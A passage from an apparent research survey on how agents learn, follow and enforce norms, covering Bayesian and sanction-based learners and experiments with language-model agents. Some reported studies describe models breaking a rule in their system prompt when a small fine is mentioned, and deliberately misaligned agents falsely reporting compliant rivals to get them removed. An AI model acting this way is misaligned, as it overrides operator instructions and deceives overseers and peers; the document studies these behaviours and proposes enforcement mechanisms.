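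The observer must also know the ordinary reasons for avoiding something, since drivers may avoid a road because of its potholes and not because it is prohibited. In the basic version, the observer rules out a prohibition as soon as it sees anyone violate it, so one violation can cause it to miss a real norm. Oren and Meneguzzi describe an extension that tolerates violations.

Probabilities offer another way to allow for violators. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists an earlier method by Cranefield and colleagues that calculates how likely it is that a candidate norm exists. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use this kind of reasoning in a game where agents collect apples. The apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, parts of the land belong to particular agents,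 and an agent's appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". A newcomer learns the norms as follows:

1. It starts with 68 candidate rules and gives each a probability of 5%. One forbids taking apples from someone else's land, and another obliges cleaners to clean the river when more than 30% of it is dirty.
2. For each rule, it predicts how an agent that wants apples would behave if the rule were in force.
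3. It compares these predictions with what the other agents do and updates each rule's probability. A rule becomes more probable when an agent gives up a reward, or takes a costly step, that the rule would explain.
4. It follows any rule whose probability reaches 95%. In another version, it selects rules at random according to their probabilities and follows them for a while, so it sometimes tries out doubtful ones.
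5. It plans how to collect apples, counting each violation of a prohibition as a cost. When an obligation comes into force, it stops collecting apples and plans how to fulfil the obligation.

### An update with numbers

Suppose the newcomer sees another agent walk past an apple on someone else's land. An apple is worth 1, and the newcomer assumes that violating a norm reduces an action's value to the other agent by 1. It also assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the better action, with the probability of each action proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its value.

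If there is no norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and passing it is worth 0, so the agent passes it with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%. If there is a norm, taking the apple is worth $1-1=0$, the same as passing it, so the probability is 50%. The odds that the norm exists are now

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.50}{0.27}\approx 0.098,$$

which is a probability of about 9%. After ten such observations, the probability is 96% and the newcomer starts to obey. If it then sees one agent take an apple, the probability falls to 94.7%, just below the threshold, and one more agent passing an apple raises it above 95% again. A violation therefore weakens the newcomer's belief without destroying it. An agent that passes an empty patch of land provides no evidence, because it gives nothing up.

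### What the learner got right and wrong

In the first experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. The comparison somewhat overstates the Bayesian learner's advantage, because the learner started with a model of the environment and a list of possible rules that included the right ones.

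The newcomer also believed in many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. When only one norm was in force, just 6% of the rules it believed in were real. Oldenburg and Tan give two main reasons. Some prohibitions were never broken because the situations they covered didn't arise. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, but the cleaners never let it get that dirty. The newcomer also updated each rule separately, so evidence for one rule often counted for similar rules with slightly different thresholds.

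The newcomer failed to learn one real norm, which obliged farmers to pay cleaners in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed to reach it. The newcomer's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4, because it couldn't distinguish an agent that tried and failed to pay from one with no obligation.

### Norms across generations

Oldenburg and Tan then tested whether norms survive when agents are replaced. Six agents, two in each role, had limited lifespans. Whenever one died, a newcomer took over its role, starting with only a 5% belief in each rule. Three agents knew the norms at the start, and each run lasted three generations.

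A prohibition on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations persisted much less reliably, and the agents could forget them even when they lived for 600 steps. Everyone obeyed the prohibition, so a newcomer could learn it from five others but could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The agents in this experiment also chose a new set of rules every ten steps, so an agent could abandon an obligation halfway through, which gave the others less evidence that the obligation existed.

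In a further experiment, three new agents with no existing norms to copy converged on shared ones. Many were useless, such as a rule against moving while facing east. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the agents' built-in preference for obeying any norm they believe exists. Another likely cause is that each agent assumes the others already know the norms, so it can mistake their exploratory behavior for knowledge of a norm.

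None of these experiments included sanctions. Oldenburg and Tan argue that designers can often build machines that want to comply, so learning what the norms are matters more than learning to be motivated by punishment. They add that sanctions could both provide evidence of norms and motivate compliance. With this method, an agent could learn that a norm exists, but not the size of the fine or the probability of detection, which it would need to weigh sanctions before acting.

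### Learning from public sanctions

In earlier work, agents learned norms from sanctions and a lot of practice. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that receives a record of every occasion on which any agent could have punished another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. The agent uses these examples to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour.

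The agents punish by "zapping" one another with a beam. An agent gets a bonus for zapping another agent if its classifier predicts that the group would disapprove of that agent's behaviour. Otherwise, it loses twice as much for the zap. It therefore learns to punish as the group does and to avoid behaviour that gets it zapped.

In one game, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, so they all benefit from agreeing on a colour but disagree about which. With the classifier, the most common colour came to make up more than half the berries on average, and the agents' total reward rose. The agents didn't zap less, so the gain came from a change in whom they zapped.

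However, the classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to arise early. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. The evidence was also noisy because agents sometimes zapped others simply to get to the berries first.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's reward rose quickly and then declined. They could not establish why. One possibility is that once enforcement succeeds and agents stop violating a norm, the classifier gets no new examples of the violation and stops classifying it as something the group disapproves of, so the behaviour returns. In the same game, agents that learned only from sanctions they observed directly did better than agents without a classifier but worse than those with the public record.

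Later work replaced agents trained on millions of steps with language models that can reason about what they see. Sarkar and colleagues put a language-model agent in a farming community where chieftains announce which fruit to harvest, and the agent must work out which chieftain the others obey. It predicts whether the community, and each chieftain, would criticise an action, and gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the community's. With this method, the agent followed the right chieftain in at least 90% of its harvests. When there was only one chieftain and everyone ignored him, the agent learned to ignore him too if five others could criticise it, but often obeyed him if only one other could. This task is easier than most norm learning, because the chieftains state the possible rules and the critics often explain what the agent did wrong.

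### The community debate

Wynn and colleagues removed those explanations. In their experiment, published in October 2026, a newcomer answers difficult multiple-choice questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two other agents. These agents follow a hidden norm about how to write a response. If the newcomer's message violates the norm, they reply only "No response." and don't share their reasoning. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, and the others on GPT-5 nano.

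All 48 norms are artificial, so that a model can't rely on norms it learned in training. Thirty-eight are writing instructions, such as including a check mark, using exactly three paragraphs or ending with "(end)". The other ten use invented words, for example replacing "therefore" with "plok". Over 50 questions, the newcomer at first only watches the others, then takes part more and more often.

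A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates hardly learned the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3, lower than when the other agents shared their reasoning unconditionally.

Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs, each with three language models.

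| Module | What it does | How often messages followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match past conversations | 61% on average |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit | 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 nano, 6% with Qwen3 8B |
| Contrastive | Compares the others' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones | Very often for some norms, never for many others |
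| Theory of Mind | Tracks its own guess and what each of the others seems to believe | 20% on six varied norms with Qwen3 8B, compared with 2% for Infer + Edit |

The choice of model mattered as much as the design. Modules running on Gemma 4 31B followed the norm about 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for the other two models. Norms that required a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase were the easiest, at 61%, while those that required an exact number of something were much harder, at 17%. Some differences had nothing to do with a norm's difficulty. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm of starting with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but one of starting with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

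The modules' instructions explain part of these results. Three of the four modules are told that there is a hidden norm, and Direct Edit is told to match the others' style. The newcomer with only a memory is told to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue", with no hint that a writing rule is the obstacle. The comparison therefore measures the effect of these hints as well as each agent's ability to find a norm. The Contrastive module is also told to use plain text without special characters when editing, which may explain some of its failures on norms that require symbols.

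### Copying irrelevant habits

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual background agents habits unrelated to the norm, such as including a star or the invented word "velmish". The better a module followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied, and many modules copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied the habits less but still copied some. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the norm, which was to include a lightning bolt, but its description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and "velmish".

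This over-imitation may be reasonable, because adding an unnecessary star does no harm, while a newcomer who leaves out the one thing that matters loses the whole discussion. Similarly, a visitor at a formal dinner might sensibly copy everything the host does.

Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's responses to 200 words, so that copying habits would leave less room for the answer. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. The others' habits now included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet and setting out at least twelve numbered steps. An agent that could distinguish norms from habits would have left these out, but accuracy and norm-following fell in nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model, both fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

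The newcomer could tell a habit from a requirement by noticing when an agent skipped the behavior and wasn't sanctioned. For example, if one background agent never writes sonnets and the others still talk to it, sonnets can't be required.

### Ignoring other agents' experience

A larger test found the same weakness in stronger models. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in simulated cafés, libraries and other public places with 50 hidden norms, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. When an agent violates a norm, a red X visible to everyone appears on that agent. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn and must then complete new tasks without any violations.

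The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, did this 55.3% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of the difficulty was in discovering the norm. People scored 88% on a sample of the norms, but this counts only the best performance on each norm, so a typical person would probably do worse.

The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came to believe that it must not move within six cells of an agent from another social group. It then watched other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but revised this belief only when it was sanctioned itself. If the rule had existed, and the enforcer had caught even 5% of violations, the chance of all 173 going unpunished would have been about one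 in 7,000. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the rule much sooner. Oldenburg and Tan suggest having a language model supply the Bayesian learner's initial probabilities for possible norms.

Li and colleagues found less over-imitation than Wynn and colleagues did. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. The results may differ because the model was stronger, or because a red X on the offender at the moment of the violation is much clearer than a refusal to talk. The test was also easier because it used only norms the model had already mastered.

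Training on some norms raised a small model's success rate on similar but unfamiliar ones from zero to only 13.7% at best, and the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. An agent with this weakness has to break a norm to learn it, which is a serious problem if the sanction is a heavy fine or expulsion.

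## Language-model agents under norms and sanctions

An operator who wants a language-model agent to follow a norm usually states it in ordinary English in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. The operator does not have to translate it into ADICO, a tuple or a goal-plan tree.

A language-model agent easily meets part of the definition of a normative agent, because it has the norm as text, separate from any plan, and can usually break that norm. It is harder to establish whether the agent works out the consequences of a violation, because no line of its code compares the fine with the fare. Researchers have to infer this from how the model's choices change when they alter the norm, the fine or the chance of detection.

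### Recognising violations in stories

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 80 short stories about a family of four. Each story lists between 6 and 30 events, such as Emily moving a tomato to a white crate. The models checked every story against ten household norms, including that vegetables belong in the refrigerator and that children must not enter crawl spaces. Three people also judged each story, and their majority answer counted as correct.

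ChatGPT-4 gave the correct answer in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations and wrongly reported one in 4% of the other cases. Given its overall score, these rates imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations. The models' scores are therefore less impressive than they look, since a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 80%.

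The models did better on prohibitions (82%) than on obligations (68%). He et al. suggest this is because prohibitions are more common in training text. Another possible reason is that a violated obligation leaves no event in the story, so the model has to detect that something didn't happen.

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five newer models that can read text and images. They chose five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote six versions of a story and drew each as a four-panel comic strip. In two versions, somebody obeys the norm and is praised in only one of them. In three others, somebody breaks it and receives no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last version,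 a bystander scolds the violator and punishes other bystanders for doing nothing. A norm that requires people to punish violations is called a metanorm.

The models answered eight questions about each story. They had to name the norm and the person it applied to, and say whether that person obeyed or broke it at the start. They also had to say whether anybody praised, gently advised or scolded the person, or punished those who failed to punish.

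| Model | Correct on text | Correct on comics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

Each model gave 240 answers in each format. GPT-4o made three mistakes on the text and 18 on the comics. Some of the extra mistakes probably came from misreading the pictures rather than misjudging norms, because the models first had to write out the story they saw and then answer from their own version.

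The models' median accuracy was lowest on stories with a metanorm, at 75%, compared with 95.8% on ordinary violations and 90.6% on stories in which people obeyed. The models often failed to recognise that a character was punishing others for not punishing a violation. An agent needs this kind of reasoning to predict what an enforcer will do, for example to judge whether a guard will get into trouble for letting a passenger go unpunished.

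All five models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. The test was also easy in one respect, because any language model's training text includes many examples of people knocking on doors and queuing. None of the questions were about what the model itself would do.

### A fine in the system prompt

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models an opportunity to break a norm. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. An employee asked for toner cartridges, and the system prompt contained a note from the legal department about a state regulation. The strictest version of the note said that purchases over $1,000 must come from vendors certified to ISO 14001, an environmental standard. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so complying cost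 an extra $2,400.

Some versions of the note also describe enforcement. In one, an audit is "unlikely" and the fine is $2,400. An assistant that considers only money should break the rule, since the expected fine is less than $2,400 unless detection is certain. In another, an audit is "likely" and the fine is $7,200, so a violation pays only if the probability of detection is below one third.

When the note stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small fine made no difference to five of them, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. With the large fine, Gemini again complied every time. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials and could be off by about ten percentage points, but these changes are much larger.

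Gemini 3 Flash therefore resembles the passenger who compares the fare with the fine, but only when a fine is mentioned. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash are closer to the "social" agents of the older literature. They complied every time under the small fine, and also when the note said the rule wasn't mandatory but the fine was large.

Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine to the rise in late pick-ups at the Haifa day-care centres, which has the same two possible explanations. The model may have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule, or it may have inferred from the note that nobody took the rule very seriously. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the small fine always came with a low chance of an audit.

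Other information in the prompt had effects just as large. When the note described the regulation in neutral terms and mentioned the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied only 8% of the time. Telling it that another company had been fined raised this to 92%. A deadline had the opposite effect. If the employee said the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time under the same conditions. The certified vendors took at least seven days to deliver and the others no more than three, so the models may have treated compliance as incompatible with the deadline.

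In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the model's answer mentioned the regulation, so most of these violations did not come from overlooking the norm. An answer that mentions the rule and then recommends the cheapest vendor may still explain poorly how the model reached its choice. The proportion of violations in which the answer left out the regulation varied between models and was largely unrelated to how often they complied. Mistral Small had the highest proportion, 7.4%, although it was among the most compliant models.

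### Paying to punish

No model in the purchasing experiment paid a fine, because each trial ended soon after the recommendation. In repeated games, agents can both receive and impose sanctions.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes one token gets back only $1.6/7\approx 0.23$ of a token, so it earns more by keeping its tokens. But if everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 32 tokens instead of 20.

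Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either takes three tokens from another member or gives that member one.

The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. A free rider contributes five tokens or fewer.

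| Player | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally cooperated less than the other models. Agents whose cooperation declined over time were more likely to justify their choices by citing game theory or the benefits of free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself lead to cooperation.

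Whether reasoning causes the problem is less clear. o3-mini cooperated more when it reasoned more, contributing an average of 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The difference between o1-mini and Llama could also have many other causes in how their developers trained them.

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. A group like Llama's, where nearly everyone contributes, has hardly anyone to punish. This doesn't explain why o3-mini at medium effort gave more rewards than punishments, since it always joined the sanctioning group but contributed about half its tokens.

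Since the agents chose their own group, the study can't show how much the sanctions changed contributions. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compares the same model with and without a punishment stage at different points in its training. Without punishment, average contributions peaked at 81% of the agents' tokens and later fell to 31%. With punishment, they stayed between 94% and 97%.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared a broader set of models and found no such benefit. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest falls in contributions, and contributions did not change for the two models that never punished. This is only a correlation across eleven models, and falling contributions may have led to more punishment. Still, a designer can't assume a punishment stage that works for one model will work for another.

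### Sanctions that one agent kept receiving

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten agents with different profiles, all running on the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate or steal from one another and set fire to buildings. A victim or witness could report an offence from anywhere in town, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. In one version, a signed record of every action served as proof. In the other, reports succeeded only as often as police in New South Wales clear up similar crimes.

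One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile contained instructions to create conflict, including through physical confrontation. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next offence was one turn, or one hour of game time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agent that received them, and suggest a sanction may have little effect if it leaves the agent's instructions unchanged.

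The reported figures suggest another explanation. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of offences, so the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report was proven. An agent that weighed the sanction correctly would therefore also have kept offending. The probability of a sanction would have to exceed $80/210$, or about 38%, for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. A test above that threshold could distinguish an agent that ignores sanctions from one that weighs them and offends because it expects a net gain.

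The other nine agents committed 28 offences when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it was certain. But in the version with certain proof, the prompt also told the agents that a reported crime would always be proven. These agents received only three sanctions between them, so the announcement may have mattered more than the punishments. The experiment used a single model, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a record system they had designed themselves.

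In a later experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town's platform dishonestly. It let its own agents' offences through and rejected all 42 complaints about them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the other organisations' agents to stop complaining, but those agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while offences against them rose only from 11 to 21. Their prompt still said that reported crimes would be proven, and they apparently gave that sentence more weight than the enforcer's record. An agent that models the enforcer should give more weight to the record.

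A language model may also respond to a sanction or a complaint with an apology. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a repeated game in which agents could apologise without giving up any points, and some expressed regret but then failed to cooperate in the next round. An apology that requires no sacrifice is no evidence that the agent will behave differently, and an enforcer that reduces penalties for apologetic agents would reward them for words alone.

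### Peers who report violators

An enforcer that can't watch everybody may ask agents to report one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three competitive environments:

- Marketing agents write posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites.
- Chatbots answer the same request in pairs, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
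- Fishing agents share a lake whose stock can collapse if they catch too much.

The norms came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards, which ban deceptive claims. Half the agents in each environment were compliant and half were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made the misaligned agents either by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments or by instructing it to win at all costs. Some of the instructions also encouraged it to misuse the reporting system. An agent that the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

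The simplest rule immediately removed any agent that was reported. With the agents trained on bad data, this rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot environments, because misaligned agents falsely reported their competitors without having been trained or told to.

On the lake, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that a marketing agent benefits from the removal of any rival, honest or not, while a fishing agent benefits most from the removal of those who overfish, so even a selfish one has a reason to report real violators. If they are right, the agents were considering the consequences of a sanction, one of the abilities that define a normative agent, but were using that ability to get others punished.

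### A reliability score for reporters

A system can guard against false reports by checking each one before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a small language model to judge whether the accused agent's recent actions broke a norm. This filters out many false reports, but an agent whose report fails the check can file another. Removing agents whose reports fail would prevent this, but it would also remove honest agents that make a single mistake.

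Their preferred mechanism gives every agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed and $f$ is the number it rejected. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. The penalty escalates because the first rejected report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

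| Rejected reports | Score with no confirmed reports | Confirmed reports needed to get back to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 36 |

Ye and Steinhardt also tried a simpler score in which every rejected report adds 1 to the denominator. One false report lowers a new agent's score from 2/3 to 1/2, and two confirmed reports restore it. An agent could therefore keep its starting score indefinitely even if a third of its reports were false. With escalating penalties, an agent that keeps filing any constant proportion of false reports, however small, eventually loses its influence.

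When one agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused. The checker examines the accused only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but two agents that have each had one report rejected must both report the same target to trigger one. If the checker confirms the violation, the system removes the accused. If it rejects the report, the reporter stays, but its future reports count for less.

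The best mechanism wrongly removed compliant agents at half the rate of the simplest rule when both removed the same share of violators. Ye and Steinhardt also give each rule a single score for how well it separates violators from compliant agents over the whole run. A score of 1 matches random removal, and higher is better. The table shows the results for agents trained on bad data.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
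|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The rule with escalating penalties came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent. The rule that removes false reporters worked better against agents explicitly told to misuse reports, because they filed so many that they soon got themselves removed. But it did worse than chance among the chatbots in the table. In the marketing environment with agents told only to win, it removed about as many violators as the escalating rule but roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

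These error rates depend on a language model's judgement of which agents broke a norm. A stronger model agreed with that judgement for 81% to 89% of agents and tended to find violations that the first had missed. Some of the agents counted as wrongly removed may therefore have broken a norm.

Removal also makes this a test of sorting agents more than of deterring them. A removed agent cannot improve its behaviour, and the scores don't measure whether the remaining agents complied more because they feared removal. A temporary suspension would show whether an agent behaved differently when it returned.

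### When nobody knows how the agent decides

Earlier architectures have a decision procedure that somebody designed. A reader of the program can find where a BOID agent ranks obligations above desires, but nobody can point to such a place in a language model. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that this makes the field's usual definition of an emerging norm unsuitable for language models. Under that definition, a norm has emerged when a given share of the population adopts a behaviour through a mechanism specified in advance, such as learning or punishment. The definition works when the experimenter builds the agents, but with a language model the mechanism may be unknown.

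Looking for human abilities instead, such as understanding what others believe, would create a similar problem. Language models might maintain norms in some way that people don't, and the search would miss them. Anagnou and Salge therefore propose a definition based only on how a group behaves, with three tests:

1. **Regularity:** the agents' behaviour becomes more alike.
2. **Social maintenance:** the regularity disappears when the agents can no longer reward or punish one another. One that persists can still count if the group maintained it in this way earlier.
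3. **Multiple equilibria:** groups that start from similar conditions can settle on different behaviours.

Anagnou and Salge consider whether the behavior in two experiments counts as a norm. In the first, agents in populations of 24 met in pairs and each chose one of ten names. A pair gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each population settled on a shared name, and different populations settled on different ones, so the result counts as a norm. In the second, a model often gave up a correct answer after reading that everyone else in a group had given the same wrong one. This does not count, because the group was only lines in the prompt and could neither reward nor punish the model. Anagnou and Salge think the model was reproducing a human habit from its training text.

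Social maintenance also requires a stake, something that an agent acts as if it cares about. An agent gives evidence of a stake when it changes its behaviour in response to others threatening that thing. If harsher sanctions change an agent's apologies but not its actions, they are not affecting a stake. By this standard, Gemini 3 Flash's switch between vendors is better evidence of a stake than anything it wrote about the regulation.

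The objection is convincing against definitions that require a particular mechanism. But the proposed tests apply to groups, so they can't determine whether a single purchasing assistant is a normative agent. The multiple-equilibria test also seems too strict. If every population of trading agents came to punish fraud, the ban on fraud would fail the test, although most people would call it a norm.

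In the ticket example, an agent that cares only about money stops buying tickets when the probability of a fine falls below 5%. A researcher could use this threshold to test a single agent, varying the probability and size of the fine and recording where the agent's choices change. An agent that also had other reasons to comply would switch at a lower probability, and one that ignored sanctions would not switch at all. The purchasing experiment came close to this test, but it described audits only as "unlikely", "possible" or "likely", so the threshold is uncertain.

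### Putting the norms outside the model

A designer can avoid part of the problem by moving decisions about norms into a component whose workings are known. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for teams in which people work with many software agents. Each agent is a BDI agent with an added memory and a language model. Its plans are written in AgentSpeak, the language Jason is based on, and a plan can call the model to write code or judge whether a task is feasible.

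Each norm is a separate record in JSON, a common data format, that specifies who is subject to the norm, whom they owe it to, when it applies and what it requires. For example, once a coding agent finishes a task, a testing agent must check the code for privacy leaks. People can also state commitments in ordinary language, such as a promise to review code within 24 hours, and the language model translates them into the formal notation.

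A "normative reasoner" then checks the agent's goals, plans and actions. It rejects or revises goals that conflict with a norm and filters out forbidden plans, such as one that writes a secret access key into the code. It also monitors actions as they happen, so if a logging tool records users' internet addresses by mistake, the agent detects the violation and deletes the addresses.

This design makes it easier to see why an agent rejected a plan, but the agent loses much of what would make it normative. The norms carry no fines, and the agent filters out forbidden plans without comparing what it would gain or lose by breaking the rule. It is closer to Meneguzzi and Luck's interpreter than to the passenger who may decide to travel without a ticket. An operator may want this behavior in a coding agent with access to users' private data.

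The reasoner also depends on the language model's judgement. If the model mistranslates a promise or wrongly reports that a task is feasible, the reasoner will apply the norms correctly to false information. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agent but have yet to implement normative reasoning across a team and test whether it helps.

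## Effects on predictability, efficiency and enforcement cost

Researchers often justify normative agents by their effect on a whole system. They argue that agents that understand norms are easier to predict, so the members of the system waste less effort getting in one another's way. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues, for example, assume that autonomous agents may behave badly or ineffectively without regulation. They give this as a reason to build norm-aware agents but don't test it. Other researchers have tested parts of the claim in simulations, mostly with agents whose preferences they knew in advance.

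### What a norm saves

When two robots meet head-on in a corridor and there is no rule about which side to take, each has to watch the other or exchange messages before it moves. Ten robots form 45 pairs that might need to negotiate, and a hundred form 4,950. With a rule that everyone keeps left, no pair needs to negotiate, as long as every robot knows the rule and expects the others to follow it.

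The saving from relying on a norm shrinks quickly as compliance falls. If a robot meets 20 others on a trip and each keeps left 99% of the time, it has an 82% chance of meeting no violator. At 95%, the chance is only 36%. When collisions are expensive, the robot still has to watch the others even when nearly all of them comply.

An agent that weighs sanctions is harder for other agents to predict than one with the rule built in. It may have a good reason to travel on the wrong side of a path, but an oncoming robot has no access to that reason. Alechina and colleagues defend such violations for the flexibility they allow, since an agent that always complies may lose an important goal by meeting a minor obligation. Replacing agents that ignore norms with norm-aware ones should make a system more predictable, but replacing agents that always comply may make it less so.

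### Predicting violations from the size of a fine

A designer usually needs to know how many agents will violate a norm, not which ones. If the agents are self-interested, like those of Fagundes and colleagues, the designer can calculate when they will violate it from the rewards, the sanction and the probability of detection.

*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) estimates the largest share of a mixed population that may violate a norm at a given fine. In one example, 60% of agents would pay up to 2 to break the norm, 30% would pay up to 3, and 10% would pay nothing. With a fine of 2, up to 90% of them may violate the norm. With a fine of 3, at most 30% may, and with a fine of 4 nobody has a reason to. The actual rate may be lower because, for example, a driver willing to pay for speeding may be stuck behind a slow car.

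The calculation's accuracy depends on how well the designer knows the agents. If the 30% would pay up to 5 to speed, they will all keep speeding at a fine of 4, when the designer expected them all to stop. The prediction is also sensitive to small errors, because agents with the same preferences all change their behaviour at the same fine.

Mistaken beliefs about detection cause a similar failure. In the ticket example, riders who care only about money buy a ticket if they think the detection probability is above 5%. An operator that inspects 6% of trips would expect them all to buy one, but none of them will if they believe the figure is 4%.

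Experience can correct some of these errors. In *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities*, Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues studied agents that start with no knowledge of the detection probability and learn from experience. The agents found violations rewarding when enforcement was lax and less so as it increased. Learning can bring behaviour closer to the designer's prediction, although the prediction may be wrong while the agents are still learning.

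Overestimates of enforcement can last much longer than underestimates because a cautious agent may get no sign that it is wrong, as in the parking simulation by Meneguzzi and colleagues. The operator then gets more compliance than its inspections justify, but could lose the extra compliance if agents start to compare their experiences.

Prediction is even harder when people make the decisions. Kammler (2025) points out that people's reactions to a new policy are highly individual and depend on their own perspectives. A new norm also has no record of past behaviour from which a designer could estimate the average reaction.

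### An enforcer that lives on fines

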